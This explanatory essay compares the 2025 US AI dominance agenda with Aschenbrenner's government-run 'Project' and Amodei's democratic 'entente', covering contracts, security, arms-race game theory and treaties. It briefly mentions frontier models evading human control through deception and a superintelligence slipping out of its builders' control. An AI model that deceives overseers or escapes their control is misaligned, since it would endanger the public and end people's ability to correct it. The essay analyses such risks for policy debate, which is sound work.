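# How far the 2025 US AI dominance agenda resembled national-project and democratic-lead AI strategies

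## The two plans, the federal measures and how to compare them

The AI dominance agenda is the policy on artificial intelligence that the US federal government has pursued since January 2025. It takes its name from an executive order (a president's written instruction to federal agencies) that President Donald Trump signed in his first week back in office. The order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Over the rest of the year, the government published an action plan, signed contracts with companies that build the most capable AI models, bought a stake in a chipmaker and started a scientific program that it compared to the Manhattan Project.

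Two texts from 2024 described how the United States and its allies might reach very powerful AI before their rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" predicted that the government would run the effort, and argued that it should. Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in AI. The language of winning and leading appears throughout both texts and the 2025 policy. How much else they have in common is harder to settle and depends on details that the slogans leave out.

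Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do complex knowledge work at or above the human level, which is roughly how *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) defines it. Superintelligence is AI much smarter than humans. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Compute is the computing power used to train and run a model, usually counted in arithmetic operations or chips.

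### The authors and why they saw a contest between states

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people might control AI systems smarter than themselves. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports his account, in which he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and the company treated this as a leak. In June he published a 165-page series of essays. By then he had also founded an investment firm focused on AGI, as Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) noted, so he had a financial interest in the future he was describing.

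Aschenbrenner treats AI as a contest between states mostly for military reasons. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, one chapter of the series, he expects superintelligence to squeeze a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares a lead of one to three years with the US-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War, when a ground war of 100 hours destroyed what was then the world's fourth-largest army. He thinks China could close the gap by building power plants faster than the United States and stealing the methods of American laboratories. His argument relies heavily on the Gulf War analogy, but the coalition fought with weapons it had already built and trained with, while a lead in AI has to be turned into weapons first. Aschenbrenner grants that unknown "frictions" could slow this down, but doubts that they would save the side that was behind.

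Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He trained as a biophysicist, ran research at OpenAI, and left to co-found Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela, according to EDRM's *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'*. His essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, came out in October 2024 and is mostly about curing diseases, mental health, poverty and the future of work. It discusses the contest between states in a few paragraphs of one of its five parts. Amodei calls the strategy "my current guess" there and credits its name to a forthcoming paper from RAND, a policy research organization. Anthropic later took a Pentagon contract and then had a dispute with the government, so Amodei is an interested party on these subjects.

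Amodei has different reasons for treating AI as a contest. He expects AI to favor health and prosperity more or less by its nature, but sees no such tendency toward democracy or peace. AI helps whoever has it, and it seems especially useful for propaganda and surveillance, which are tools of autocrats. He therefore thinks people have to work for a democratic outcome, and he wants democracies to be strong enough to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world.

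"Powerful AI" is Amodei's term; he finds "AGI" imprecise and loaded with hype. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. This is well above the usual bar for AGI and overlaps with the early stages of what Aschenbrenner calls superintelligence, so the two are worried about roughly the same kind of system.

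### The federal measures in order

The agenda's main steps in 2025 were these:

- On January 20, Trump revoked President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, along with dozens of other Biden orders and memoranda.
- On January 23, he signed Executive Order 14179, which set dominance as the goal and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.
- On July 14, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million.
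- On July 23, the White House published the AI Action Plan.
- On August 22, the chipmaker Intel announced that the government would take a stake of about ten percent in the company.
- On November 24, Trump signed the order that launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program to speed up scientific research with AI.

*Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked the Biden order, as one item on a long list, three days before Executive Order 14179. Trump's letter to Congress in March names it as the order that did so. People often confuse the two January orders, and the administration has done so itself. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order from December of that year, credits the revocation to Executive Order 14179. That order told officials to review everything agencies had done under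 the Biden order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of dominance. It defined "artificial intelligence" by pointing to an existing statute but did not define "dominance".

Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety on his first day in office. But Biden's order of January 14, 2025, on building infrastructure for AI, stayed in force until July 23, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

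### What the Biden order had asked of developers

The revoked order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), was long and covered many subjects, including civil rights and hiring, but its requirements for frontier developers were much narrower. It invoked the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense, to have the Commerce Department collect reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model". The term referred to a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping amateurs make biological weapons or by evading human control through deception.

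A company had to report its training plans and how it protected the training from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make it work) and how the company guarded them. Finally, it had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system do harm, and what it had done about the problems they found.

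Until the Commerce Department set its own thresholds, the reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. A real training run would take longer because it never reaches the theoretical maximum.

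The Biden reporting rule required a company to tell the government if its red team found that its model could help someone build a weapon. It did not require a license, so the company could still release the model. In this comparison, a safety condition is a rule that makes building, releasing or exporting an AI system depend on a finding about its risks. The reporting rule did not meet that definition, though it gave officials information that a later safety condition could have used.

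The Biden order's requirements for frontier developers are therefore hard to reconcile with the White House's later description of the order as an "attempt to paralyze this industry". The rest of the order gives that description slightly more support. It directed agencies to make safety guidelines mandatory, where they could, for operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids, and a developer might reasonably have expected to face similar requirements later. But in January 2025 the federal government removed a way of monitoring frontier AI rather than a restriction on it, and with it the most obvious basis for adding restrictions later.

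The change of emphasis continued after 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift from AI safety (making systems behave as people intend) to AI security (protecting them from outside threats such as cyberattacks).

### Six features

Words like "race", "lead" and "dominance" fit almost any ambitious policy. Six features separate one policy from another more reliably.

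1. Who directs the work. Somebody decides which model to train next, and in a national project that person answers to the government. The researchers need not be civil servants. In *The Project*, the chapter that describes his predicted national effort, Aschenbrenner suggests an arrangement like the Defense Department's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, private firms that build what the department orders. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines a stricter version, in which the government centralizes development under its direct control.

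2. Who pays and who owns. A government can buy a product, give a grant or hold shares. Only shares make it an owner, and an owner without a vote directs nothing.

3. How the work is secured. A trained model is a computer file, and a spy who copies the file has the model. A country can be two years ahead in research and, after one good burglary, not ahead at all.

4. Who belongs to the coalition. It may be one country or an alliance. Members have some say in the work or some claim on its results. Customers have a contract.

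5. What the lead is for. A lead is the time a rival would need to match the leader's present capability. The leader can use it to gain military superiority, to win markets or to bargain. It can also spend the lead, in the phrase Aschenbrenner uses, by slowing down to make systems safer while staying in front. These uses compete, since nobody can spend the same six months twice.

6. What could slow or stop development. A safety condition could, and so could an official with the authority to halt a training run. A shortage of electricity would slow things down as well, but it would do so whether or not the next model was dangerous.

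Suppose two governments both adopt the slogan "First in AI". The first sets up a national laboratory whose director reports to the prime minister. The treasury pays for it and owns the models. The intelligence service vets the staff, who work on a guarded site. Eleven allied democracies send researchers and share the results. The government wants to be two years ahead so that it can stop for six months to test and still be in the lead, and an inspectorate can order the stop.

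The second government lets five companies build what they like. Investors fund and own the models, and each company chooses its own security measures. Any country with the money can buy from the companies, and allies have no special role. The government wants to be ahead so that it can sell more abroad, and training slows down only when funds run short. Ministers from the two governments could still give identical speeches.

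### Resemble, realize, distort

A policy resembles a plan if it shares some of these features. It realizes the plan if it also serves the plan's purpose. It distorts the plan if it keeps the means but drops whatever made them acceptable to the plan's author. For example, a third government might copy the first one's guarded laboratory but leave out the inspectorate and the six months of testing. It would have kept nearly all of the plan's features, but if the author wanted the laboratory in order to gain time for testing, it would have distorted the plan.

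Aschenbrenner and Amodei both attached conditions of this kind. Aschenbrenner says he believes in the private sector and would almost never recommend heavy government involvement in an industry. He accepts it for superintelligence because he thinks companies cannot keep the secrets, should not command the weapons and will not slow down when they need to. Amodei pairs military superiority with an offer to share AI's benefits with a growing circle of countries. Neither defended a version of his plan that lacked these conditions.

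None of the three words implies that officials read either text or took their ideas from it. The ideas were already circulating. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before Aschenbrenner wrote. It also notes that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended one for AGI.

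The agenda is also a bundle of measures from different departments, and one of them may resemble a plan that the others ignore.

Aschenbrenner's text is harder to compare with policy because it is a forecast as well as a proposal. He says his main claim, that the government will take over whether or not one likes it, is "not normative, but descriptive." He also allows that the forecast could come true in a form he would hate, since he calls The Project inevitable but not inevitably good. He expected it to be under way by late 2026, 2027 or 2028. That period has barely begun, so the absence of a full national project in 2025 does not count against the prediction, though it is relevant to whether the policies of 2025 were already carrying out the plan.

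Amodei's views have changed since 2024. Anthropic backed transparency laws in 2025, and by mid-2026 Amodei was calling for binding regulation of the kind that governs cars, airplanes and drugs. A fair comparison uses what "Machines of Loving Grace" asked for when it appeared, because almost any 2025 policy would look like a distortion if judged against demands Amodei first made a year later.

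## What a government-led AI project was supposed to be

Aschenbrenner describes the national project in one chapter of Situational Awareness and makes much of the case for it in the chapter before. He leaves the details as "a story for another day" and is more committed to some parts of the proposal than to others.

| Part | What Aschenbrenner describes | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | The US government is "at the helm" | Predicts it, "one way or another" |
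| Developers | The leading laboratories merge, more or less "voluntarily" | Predicts it; a joint venture with cloud companies is one possible form |
| Money | Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power | Predicts it |
| Site | A few hundred core researchers move to a secure location | Predicts it for late 2026, 2027 or 2028 |
| Command | The government sets up a chain of command, and key officials need Senate confirmation | Argues for the chain of command; suggests confirmation in a footnote |
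| Inner coalition | Close democratic allies pool their resources to build superintelligence | Predicts it early in the chapter, later calls it a "free variable" |
| Outer offer | Other countries get the peaceful benefits if they accept limits | Calls it a "free variable" |

He uses "free variable" for anything his forecast leaves open, which also includes whether the project is competent. The Project could therefore match his forecast even if the United States ran it badly and without allies.

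Aschenbrenner's model for the inner coalition is the Quebec Agreement, the secret 1943 pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. They promised not to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. Aschenbrenner would bring in Britain for the AI company DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for their place in the chip supply chain, and NATO members for their industry. He also hopes the allies would check how the United States used its power, which gives them a much bigger role than that of customers. He wants Senate confirmation because Congress, and even the vice president, did not know about the Manhattan Project. The Quebec Agreement is an awkward precedent because Congress did not know about it either, and in 1946 passed a law that cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain.

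He models the outer offer on Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology. The coalition would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with other countries, including non-democracies, and promise not to use it offensively against them. In return, those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments and accept restrictions on uses with military potential. China would get its offer, along with a guarantee of noninterference in its affairs, once it was clear that the United States would win.

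*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a blog post that checks his forecasts against events, raises a good objection to the nuclear comparison. A bomb needs uranium-235 or plutonium-239, which states can guard. A thief can copy stolen model weights without limit, and the Chinese company DeepSeek showed with its R1 model in January 2025 how far methods spread through papers and reverse engineering. Aschenbrenner's essay contains a partial answer, since computing clusters are scarce even if weights are easy to copy. He expected clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars to leave only two or three leading developers.

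### Why he expected the government to step in

Aschenbrenner's forecast draws on his memory of early 2020. In late February hardly anyone in authority took the coronavirus seriously, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. He expects officials to ignore AI in the same way until it is close enough to frighten them, and then to overreact. He sees a similar pattern in the history of the atomic bomb. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for about $6,000 in research funding, and the full effort began only in December 1941.

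Both cases support the claim that governments act late and on a huge scale, but give less support to the claim that a government will take command of an industry. In the pandemic, the federal government paid drug companies to develop vaccines and left them as separate, competing firms.

### The argument for state control

Apart from the forecast, Aschenbrenner argues that the government ought to take charge. His argument runs roughly like this:

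1. Superintelligence will give whoever has it a decisive military advantage.
2. Private companies cannot stop foreign intelligence services from stealing it.
3. Chief executives should not command something that powerful.
4. Regulation is too slow for the year or so in which everything will happen.
5. So the government has to take charge, whichever administration is in office.

He goes further than the Gulf War comparison and thinks a lead of a couple of years would let a country destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage them, and missile defenses would stop whatever was left. He thinks a lead of a few months might be enough during an "intelligence explosion", when AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

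In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this premise for the sake of argument and work out what it requires. Capabilities would have to jump, because if they rose gradually, rivals could keep up by building their own systems, or see the danger coming and interfere. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear retaliation, since a country that can still destroy American cities still has a deterrent. If AI spreads through economies over decades, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the country that invents it first may gain no decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner responds to such doubts by arguing that no "godlike" advances are necessary, because a billion superintelligent scientists would soon leave older militaries hopelessly outclassed. He may well be right about militaries without superintelligence, but his argument does not show how long a rival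 would take to acquire it.

The argument about theft is stronger. Aschenbrenner doubts that any company could withstand full-scale Chinese espionage. Adequate security would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work inside a SCIF (a facility built for handling secrets), limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and physical protection for data centers. He says that security alone is, in some sense, reason enough for a government project. Katzke and Futerman answer that the Manhattan Project had government protection and still leaked to the Soviet Union. They add that harsh security may drive away talented researchers, and that concentrating the work in one place gives an enemy a single target. The need for spy-proof laboratories is also a good reason for the government to guard them, but it could do so without choosing which model they train next.

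Aschenbrenner supports his premise about command by asking readers to imagine Elon Musk with final command of the nuclear arsenal. He argues that elections, courts, constitutional checks and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained American power for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* takes this as a reference to OpenAI in November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman and reinstated him within five days, after about 700 employees threatened to resign.

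The nuclear example is less reassuring than Aschenbrenner suggests, because an American president can order a launch alone. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares that authority with the power of AI chief executives to release a model, and finds it dangerous in both cases to leave so much to one person. Aschenbrenner himself warns in *Situational Awareness* that a dictator with robotic soldiers would no longer have to fear coups or rebellions, because the machines would obey perfectly. This weakens his own argument, since such machines would not refuse an illegal order from an elected president either, and the generals his argument relies on would matter much less. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a superintelligence would have to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, but they doubt that a hurried, secret project could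 work out how to do this well.

Aschenbrenner rejects regulation because he expects the critical period to resemble a war. In his example, safety measurements on a new system are ambiguous, and officials are considering whether to delay the next training run by three months. Then they learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He thinks a body that spends years writing standards could not make that decision, though he allows that regulation might suit a world in which AI developed more slowly. This premise, like the military one, therefore depends on the speed of the intelligence explosion. It also depends on the government being good at such decisions. He is "not confident" that it would be, though he believes startups would do worse. His own account of officials ignoring the bomb for two years is a reason to doubt that the government would decide well.

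### Two years or two months

Aschenbrenner argues that a lead in the AI race would help with safety, because researchers may need to slow down during the intelligence explosion, perhaps by six months, to make sure they can control what they are building. They might also move a large share of their computing power from making systems more capable to making them safe.

If the United States had a two-year lead, it could wait six months and still be eighteen months ahead, assuming its rival kept the same pace, but with a two-month lead the same delay would leave it four months behind. Aschenbrenner expects that a government with only a two-month lead would not wait at all.

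Other parts of The Project serve the same purpose. Competing laboratories cannot easily pause, because any that stops falls behind the others. Merging them would remove that pressure within the country. Better security matters because the theft of a model would end the lead immediately. But The Project has no safety condition in the sense used in this comparison. Somebody in the chain of command could order a delay, but no rule says when they must. Aschenbrenner would presumably argue that nobody can write a good rule in advance for a situation that changes every week. Safety therefore depends on the judgment of a few officials at the moment when they have the most reason to continue.

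Aschenbrenner calls the idea of a treaty instead of an AI race "fanciful". He bases this on nuclear arms control. The agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so a country that cheated by building a few more gained little. A world with no nuclear weapons would be less stable, because the first country to cheat could threaten everyone else. He thinks an AI treaty would have the same weakness if a few months' lead in AI is decisive.

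### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman reply that the assumptions behind the race are also the best reasons to avoid it. If superintelligence can disarm a nuclear power, China or Russia would have good reason to attack American data centers before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited.

They see only three ways for the United States to escape this danger. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there is no race to win. The United States might hide the project, but the construction and power use would be hard to conceal. Or its rivals might hold back because they think they could still win, but that requires a close race, in which nobody has six months to spare. The objection applies directly to the lead argument, because a lead big enough to leave time for safety work is also big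 enough to frighten rivals.

Aschenbrenner recognizes some of this. He expects "tremendous" incentives for a first strike and hopes his offer to China will prevent a last attempt at sabotage. But he would make the offer once American victory was certain, when China would have the most to fear and the least reason to trust a promise of noninterference.

Katzke and Futerman raise two further dangers. Losing control of a system that can defeat the world's armies would be catastrophic, and a race leaves less time to learn how to control it. Whoever did control the system would also have the same decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country, so an American victory could end the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

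They accept that a frightened government might race anyway. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it builds. But the 20 percent figure depends on what China expects the United States to do, and an agreement that lowered it below 10 percent would reverse the decision.

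They model this as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their printed table swaps the last two numbers, but their argument only works with the order given here.) Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Restraint is then worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. They therefore think inspections could be far from perfect and still keep both sides out of a race.

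The payoffs are only illustrative, and the payoff for racing alone matters most. If it were 12 instead of 2, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner in effect sets it high because he thinks the technical problem of controlling superintelligence is solvable and trusts American institutions with the result. Katzke and Futerman set it low because they doubt that a winner would keep control of the technology or remain a democracy. This difference explains much of their disagreement about treaties.

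Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic about checking compliance. They would supplement satellites, which can detect giant data centers, with whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls on the chips themselves. In a footnote, they concede that checking would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power for it.

### Who would design it

Aschenbrenner complained in 2024 that almost nobody had worked out how to organize The Project. Jeremie and Edouard Harris addressed much of this in *America's Superintelligence Project*, published in April 2025. Most of the report concerns security, including the hardware supply chain, personnel and side channels (signals such as power use or radio emissions that can reveal what a computer is doing). It covers AI control and the chain of command more briefly, and discusses ownership and funding only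 after its conclusion. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, also from 2025, deals with the stricter, government-run version. A president starting The Project would have far more published advice about keeping spies out than Aschenbrenner could cite in 2024. Better security would not solve the constitutional problem that Katzke and Futerman raise, which is much harder.

### Nationalization, Apollo and the commission's version

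People often describe The Project as nationalization, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* does so repeatedly. Aschenbrenner writes that it could be "literal nationalization" but need not be, and he expects something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing. He points out that private companies make components for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a finished one, so his version would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction. He also expects companies to return to civilian products once the danger has passed. Boeing, for example, built bombers with the military and then used the technology for the 707 airliner.

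Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) calls for public ownership. He shares Aschenbrenner's view that AI is a weapon of mass destruction that private owners should not control, but he is also concerned about people's jobs and freedom. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates "hard" nationalization (outright ownership) from a "soft" kind in which the government takes shares or a cut of the profits. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a 50 percent public stake in large AI companies counts as soft. The Project fits neither category well, because the categories describe ownership and the Project is defined by who gives the orders. A government could direct everything through contracts without holding any shares, and even a half stake would not require it to direct anything.

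The R Street Institute's main objection still applies to The Project. Competing firms try different ideas and learn which ones work, while a government partner has to pick firms and technical approaches in advance. A merged laboratory would lose some of the variety that gave the United States its lead. Aschenbrenner credits startups with turning AI from an academic science project into a commercial success. He thinks the final stage is different because competition would then push companies to race through the intelligence explosion.

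Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, raises a more basic objection, arguing that governments can no longer monopolize AI development as they did the bomb. The Project needs only a large lead, not a worldwide monopoly. But the outer offer is weaker if other countries can get much of the technology elsewhere.

The Project would also differ from the Apollo program. NASA, a civilian agency, ran Apollo in public view, with contractors building the spacecraft, and the prize was mostly prestige. The Project would be secret and military at first, and much bigger. The New Atlantis cites Aschenbrenner's figure that the Manhattan and Apollo programs each cost 0.4 percent of GDP at their peaks, or about $100 billion a year today. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to appropriate trillions for the Project.

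The closest official text is the first of 32 recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). It asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. To carry this out, Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the defense secretary would give AI-related goods a "DX" rating, which makes suppliers fill those orders before others. All twelve commissioners voted to approve the report as a whole.

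The recommendation covers funding and urgency but does not mention a merger, a secure site, allies, a chain of command or slowing down for safety. Congress could follow it fully by paying several competing companies to work faster, without most of what Aschenbrenner thought would make a race survivable. In this comparison, the recommendation comes close to a distortion of The Project. It was written a year before the Genesis Mission order used the Manhattan Project's name in a similar way.

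Katzke and Futerman noted in December 2024 that the case for a superintelligence race was gaining influence but had so far had little effect on military or industrial policy. The dominant view in Washington was that the United States should stay ahead of China in technology generally, which does not require a plan to build superintelligence.

### The forecast so far

The period in which Aschenbrenner expected The Project to start has only just begun, but some of the events he thought would lead to it have happened. He predicted that AI would outperform people with PhDs at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* records a rise in AI scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, from 60 percent when he wrote to 94.3 percent by May 2026. He also expected a frightening demonstration, such as AI helping novices make biological weapons or hacking critical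 systems by itself. Anthropic's warning in 2026 that its Claude Mythos model was too powerful for immediate public release may count as one. New calls for nationalization followed, according to the R Street Institute.

Talk of a Manhattan Project for AI came earlier than Leopold Aschenbrenner had expected. He imagined frightened officials asking around 2026 or 2027 whether they needed one. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended one in November 2024, and by February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright was calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons recounts. Aschenbrenner also thought the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated the laboratories could trigger a government-led project, but no such discovery has led the government to take charge.

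The US has not built the institutions that Aschenbrenner expected. By May 2026, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found no merger of laboratories, no trillions from Congress and no coordinated coalition of democracies. In October, Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). The task force coordinates federal policy and consults the public and industry, but it has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. It resembles a national security project a little, in that an intelligence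 chief leads it. Days before creating it, Trump said that AI executives had signed a voluntary accord under which their companies would in effect police themselves, whereas Aschenbrenner had expected the companies to "voluntarily" give up their independence.

Aschenbrenner's forecast may be hard to prove wrong, because he wrote that the project could be "nominally private" and that the government would be involved "in some form". A few large defense contracts might fit that description. His more specific predictions are easier to check. He expected that by the end of 2028 a few hundred of the country's best AI researchers would be working together at a secure site, and a trillion-dollar computing cluster would be being built at record speed. He also thought an early start would be much better than a late one, because the government would need a couple of years to secure the laboratories and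 build a working merged team. He expected the intelligence explosion to be under way by 2028 or 2029, so on his schedule most of that preparation should be starting now.

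## What a lead for democracies was supposed to be

An entente, such as the one Britain and France reached in 1904, is an understanding between states that stops short of a formal alliance. Amodei uses the word for a coalition of democracies that would gain "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI. The coalition would secure the chip supply chain, build better models quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.

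The coalition would then use its advantage as both a stick and a carrot. The stick is military superiority, and the carrot is a share in AI's benefits, offered to a growing number of countries in exchange for supporting the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition to receive the benefits and avoid a war with a stronger enemy. Amodei calls the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won for good. He admits that getting there would take "extraordinarily wise decisions" about balancing the carrot and the stick.

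Amodei and Aschenbrenner both compare their offers to Atoms for Peace, but Aschenbrenner would promise not to interfere in China's affairs, while Amodei wants democracies to use their better AI to get uncensored information into autocracies. He imagines dissidents everywhere carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. The difference would matter a great deal to China, because accepting Amodei's offer would mean letting in a technology meant to help its citizens remove their government.

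*Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) supports the strategy and describes how it might work. China would get the benefits only if it stopped its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. AI would then make censorship ineffective, and Chinese citizens would build a movement for democratic reform. Corr even thinks Beijing might lift censorship voluntarily because the benefits would be so large. But Beijing could read the whole plan too, so unless it had already lost, it would have little reason to accept those terms.

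### What the argument needs

Amodei never sets out his reasoning as a chain, but it needs something like these premises:

1. Powerful AI may arrive within a few years, and it will largely determine which countries are strong.
2. AI does not favor democracy by its nature and may well favor dictators.
3. Chips are the main bottleneck, and democracies can control who gets them.
4. Even a short lead is valuable, because the leader can set terms or turn the lead into a longer one.
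5. Most countries will prefer a share of the benefits to a contest.
6. People can keep control of AI that they build quickly.
7. The democracies in front will stay democratic.

Amodei argues for the first two at the greatest length. In his mid-2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he imagines a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million working on military strategy, another 10 million on making drones, and so on. He thinks an army three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The comparison has the same weakness as Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison, since the Marines already have their rifles.

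RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) disputes that the race has a finish line. Its author thinks American national security circles are preparing to race to AGI, when the real contest is a long effort to spread AI through the country. On that view, being a year ahead at the frontier is worth much less. The name "entente" also came from RAND, so RAND has published, or planned to publish, quite different advice on the subject.

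Amodei barely defends the sixth and seventh premises in his 2024 passage on the entente. Most of the serious objections are to these two, and he spends much more time on them in his later essays.

### Neither a merger nor an empire

Amodei wrote in 2024 that the entente would require close cooperation between private AI companies and democratic governments, which assumes that the companies remain private. The entente does not need merged laboratories, a secret site or a chain of command. He later wrote that democracies could manage the race between their own companies through a common legal framework, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted to end that race by merging the competitors. Still, a country could run a national project and belong to an entente at the same time.

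The entente is harder to separate from the hegemony of one country. The two differ only if the other members have some say, and the 2024 essay does not explain how members would make decisions. Since American companies build most of the leading models, an entente without rules could easily become American dominance in practice. Some of its supporters would accept that outcome. Max Tegmark reports in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that people in private call the same strategy "hegemony" or "crush China".

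| Feature | The Project | The entente in 2024 | Hegemony of one country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who directs the work | The government | Private companies, in cooperation with governments | Either |
| Who pays and owns | Congress pays; ownership is open | Left open | Either |
| How to secure the work | Guarded site and vetted staff | Control of the chip supply chain | Whatever protects the lead |
| Who belongs | Close allies, ideally | Democracies, then a wider group of supporters | One country and its customers |
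| What the lead is for | Military superiority and time for safety work | Setting terms that favor democracy | The leader's own power |
| What could slow development | Officials' judgment | Nothing specified | The leader's own interests |

Two months after Amodei's essay, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) made a similar proposal, urging the United States to work with its allies to secure "democratic advantage" in frontier AI. Amodei later thanked two of its four authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jason Matheny, for comments on his mid-2026 essay.

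### From coalition to compute advantage

The next version came in Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, about a week after DeepSeek released R1. Many people saw the model as evidence that China could do without large numbers of American chips. Amodei disagreed. He guessed that new ideas were cutting the cost of a given level of ability by about a factor of four each year. He argued that companies respond by spending as much as before, or more, to train smarter models, rather than by buying fewer chips. He judged that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, at a cost in line with this trend.

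Amodei still expected chips to decide the contest. He thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips, worth around $1 billion. Smugglers might hide purchases of that size, but he doubted anyone could hide purchases of $10 billion or $100 billion.

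In his view, if China got millions of chips, the world would be bipolar, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If it did not, only "the US and its allies" would have the best models, at least for a while, and they might make that lead last by using AI to build better AI.

By then, the offer to share AI's benefits had been reduced to a footnote, in which Amodei writes that he wants to keep authoritarian countries from military dominance, but not to deny them advances in science, medicine and quality of life. Running powerful AI also takes chips, so a country without them would depend on others for those benefits, and he does not explain who would provide them or on what terms. ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter, discussed the tension between export controls and sharing AI's benefits in an interview with him the following month.

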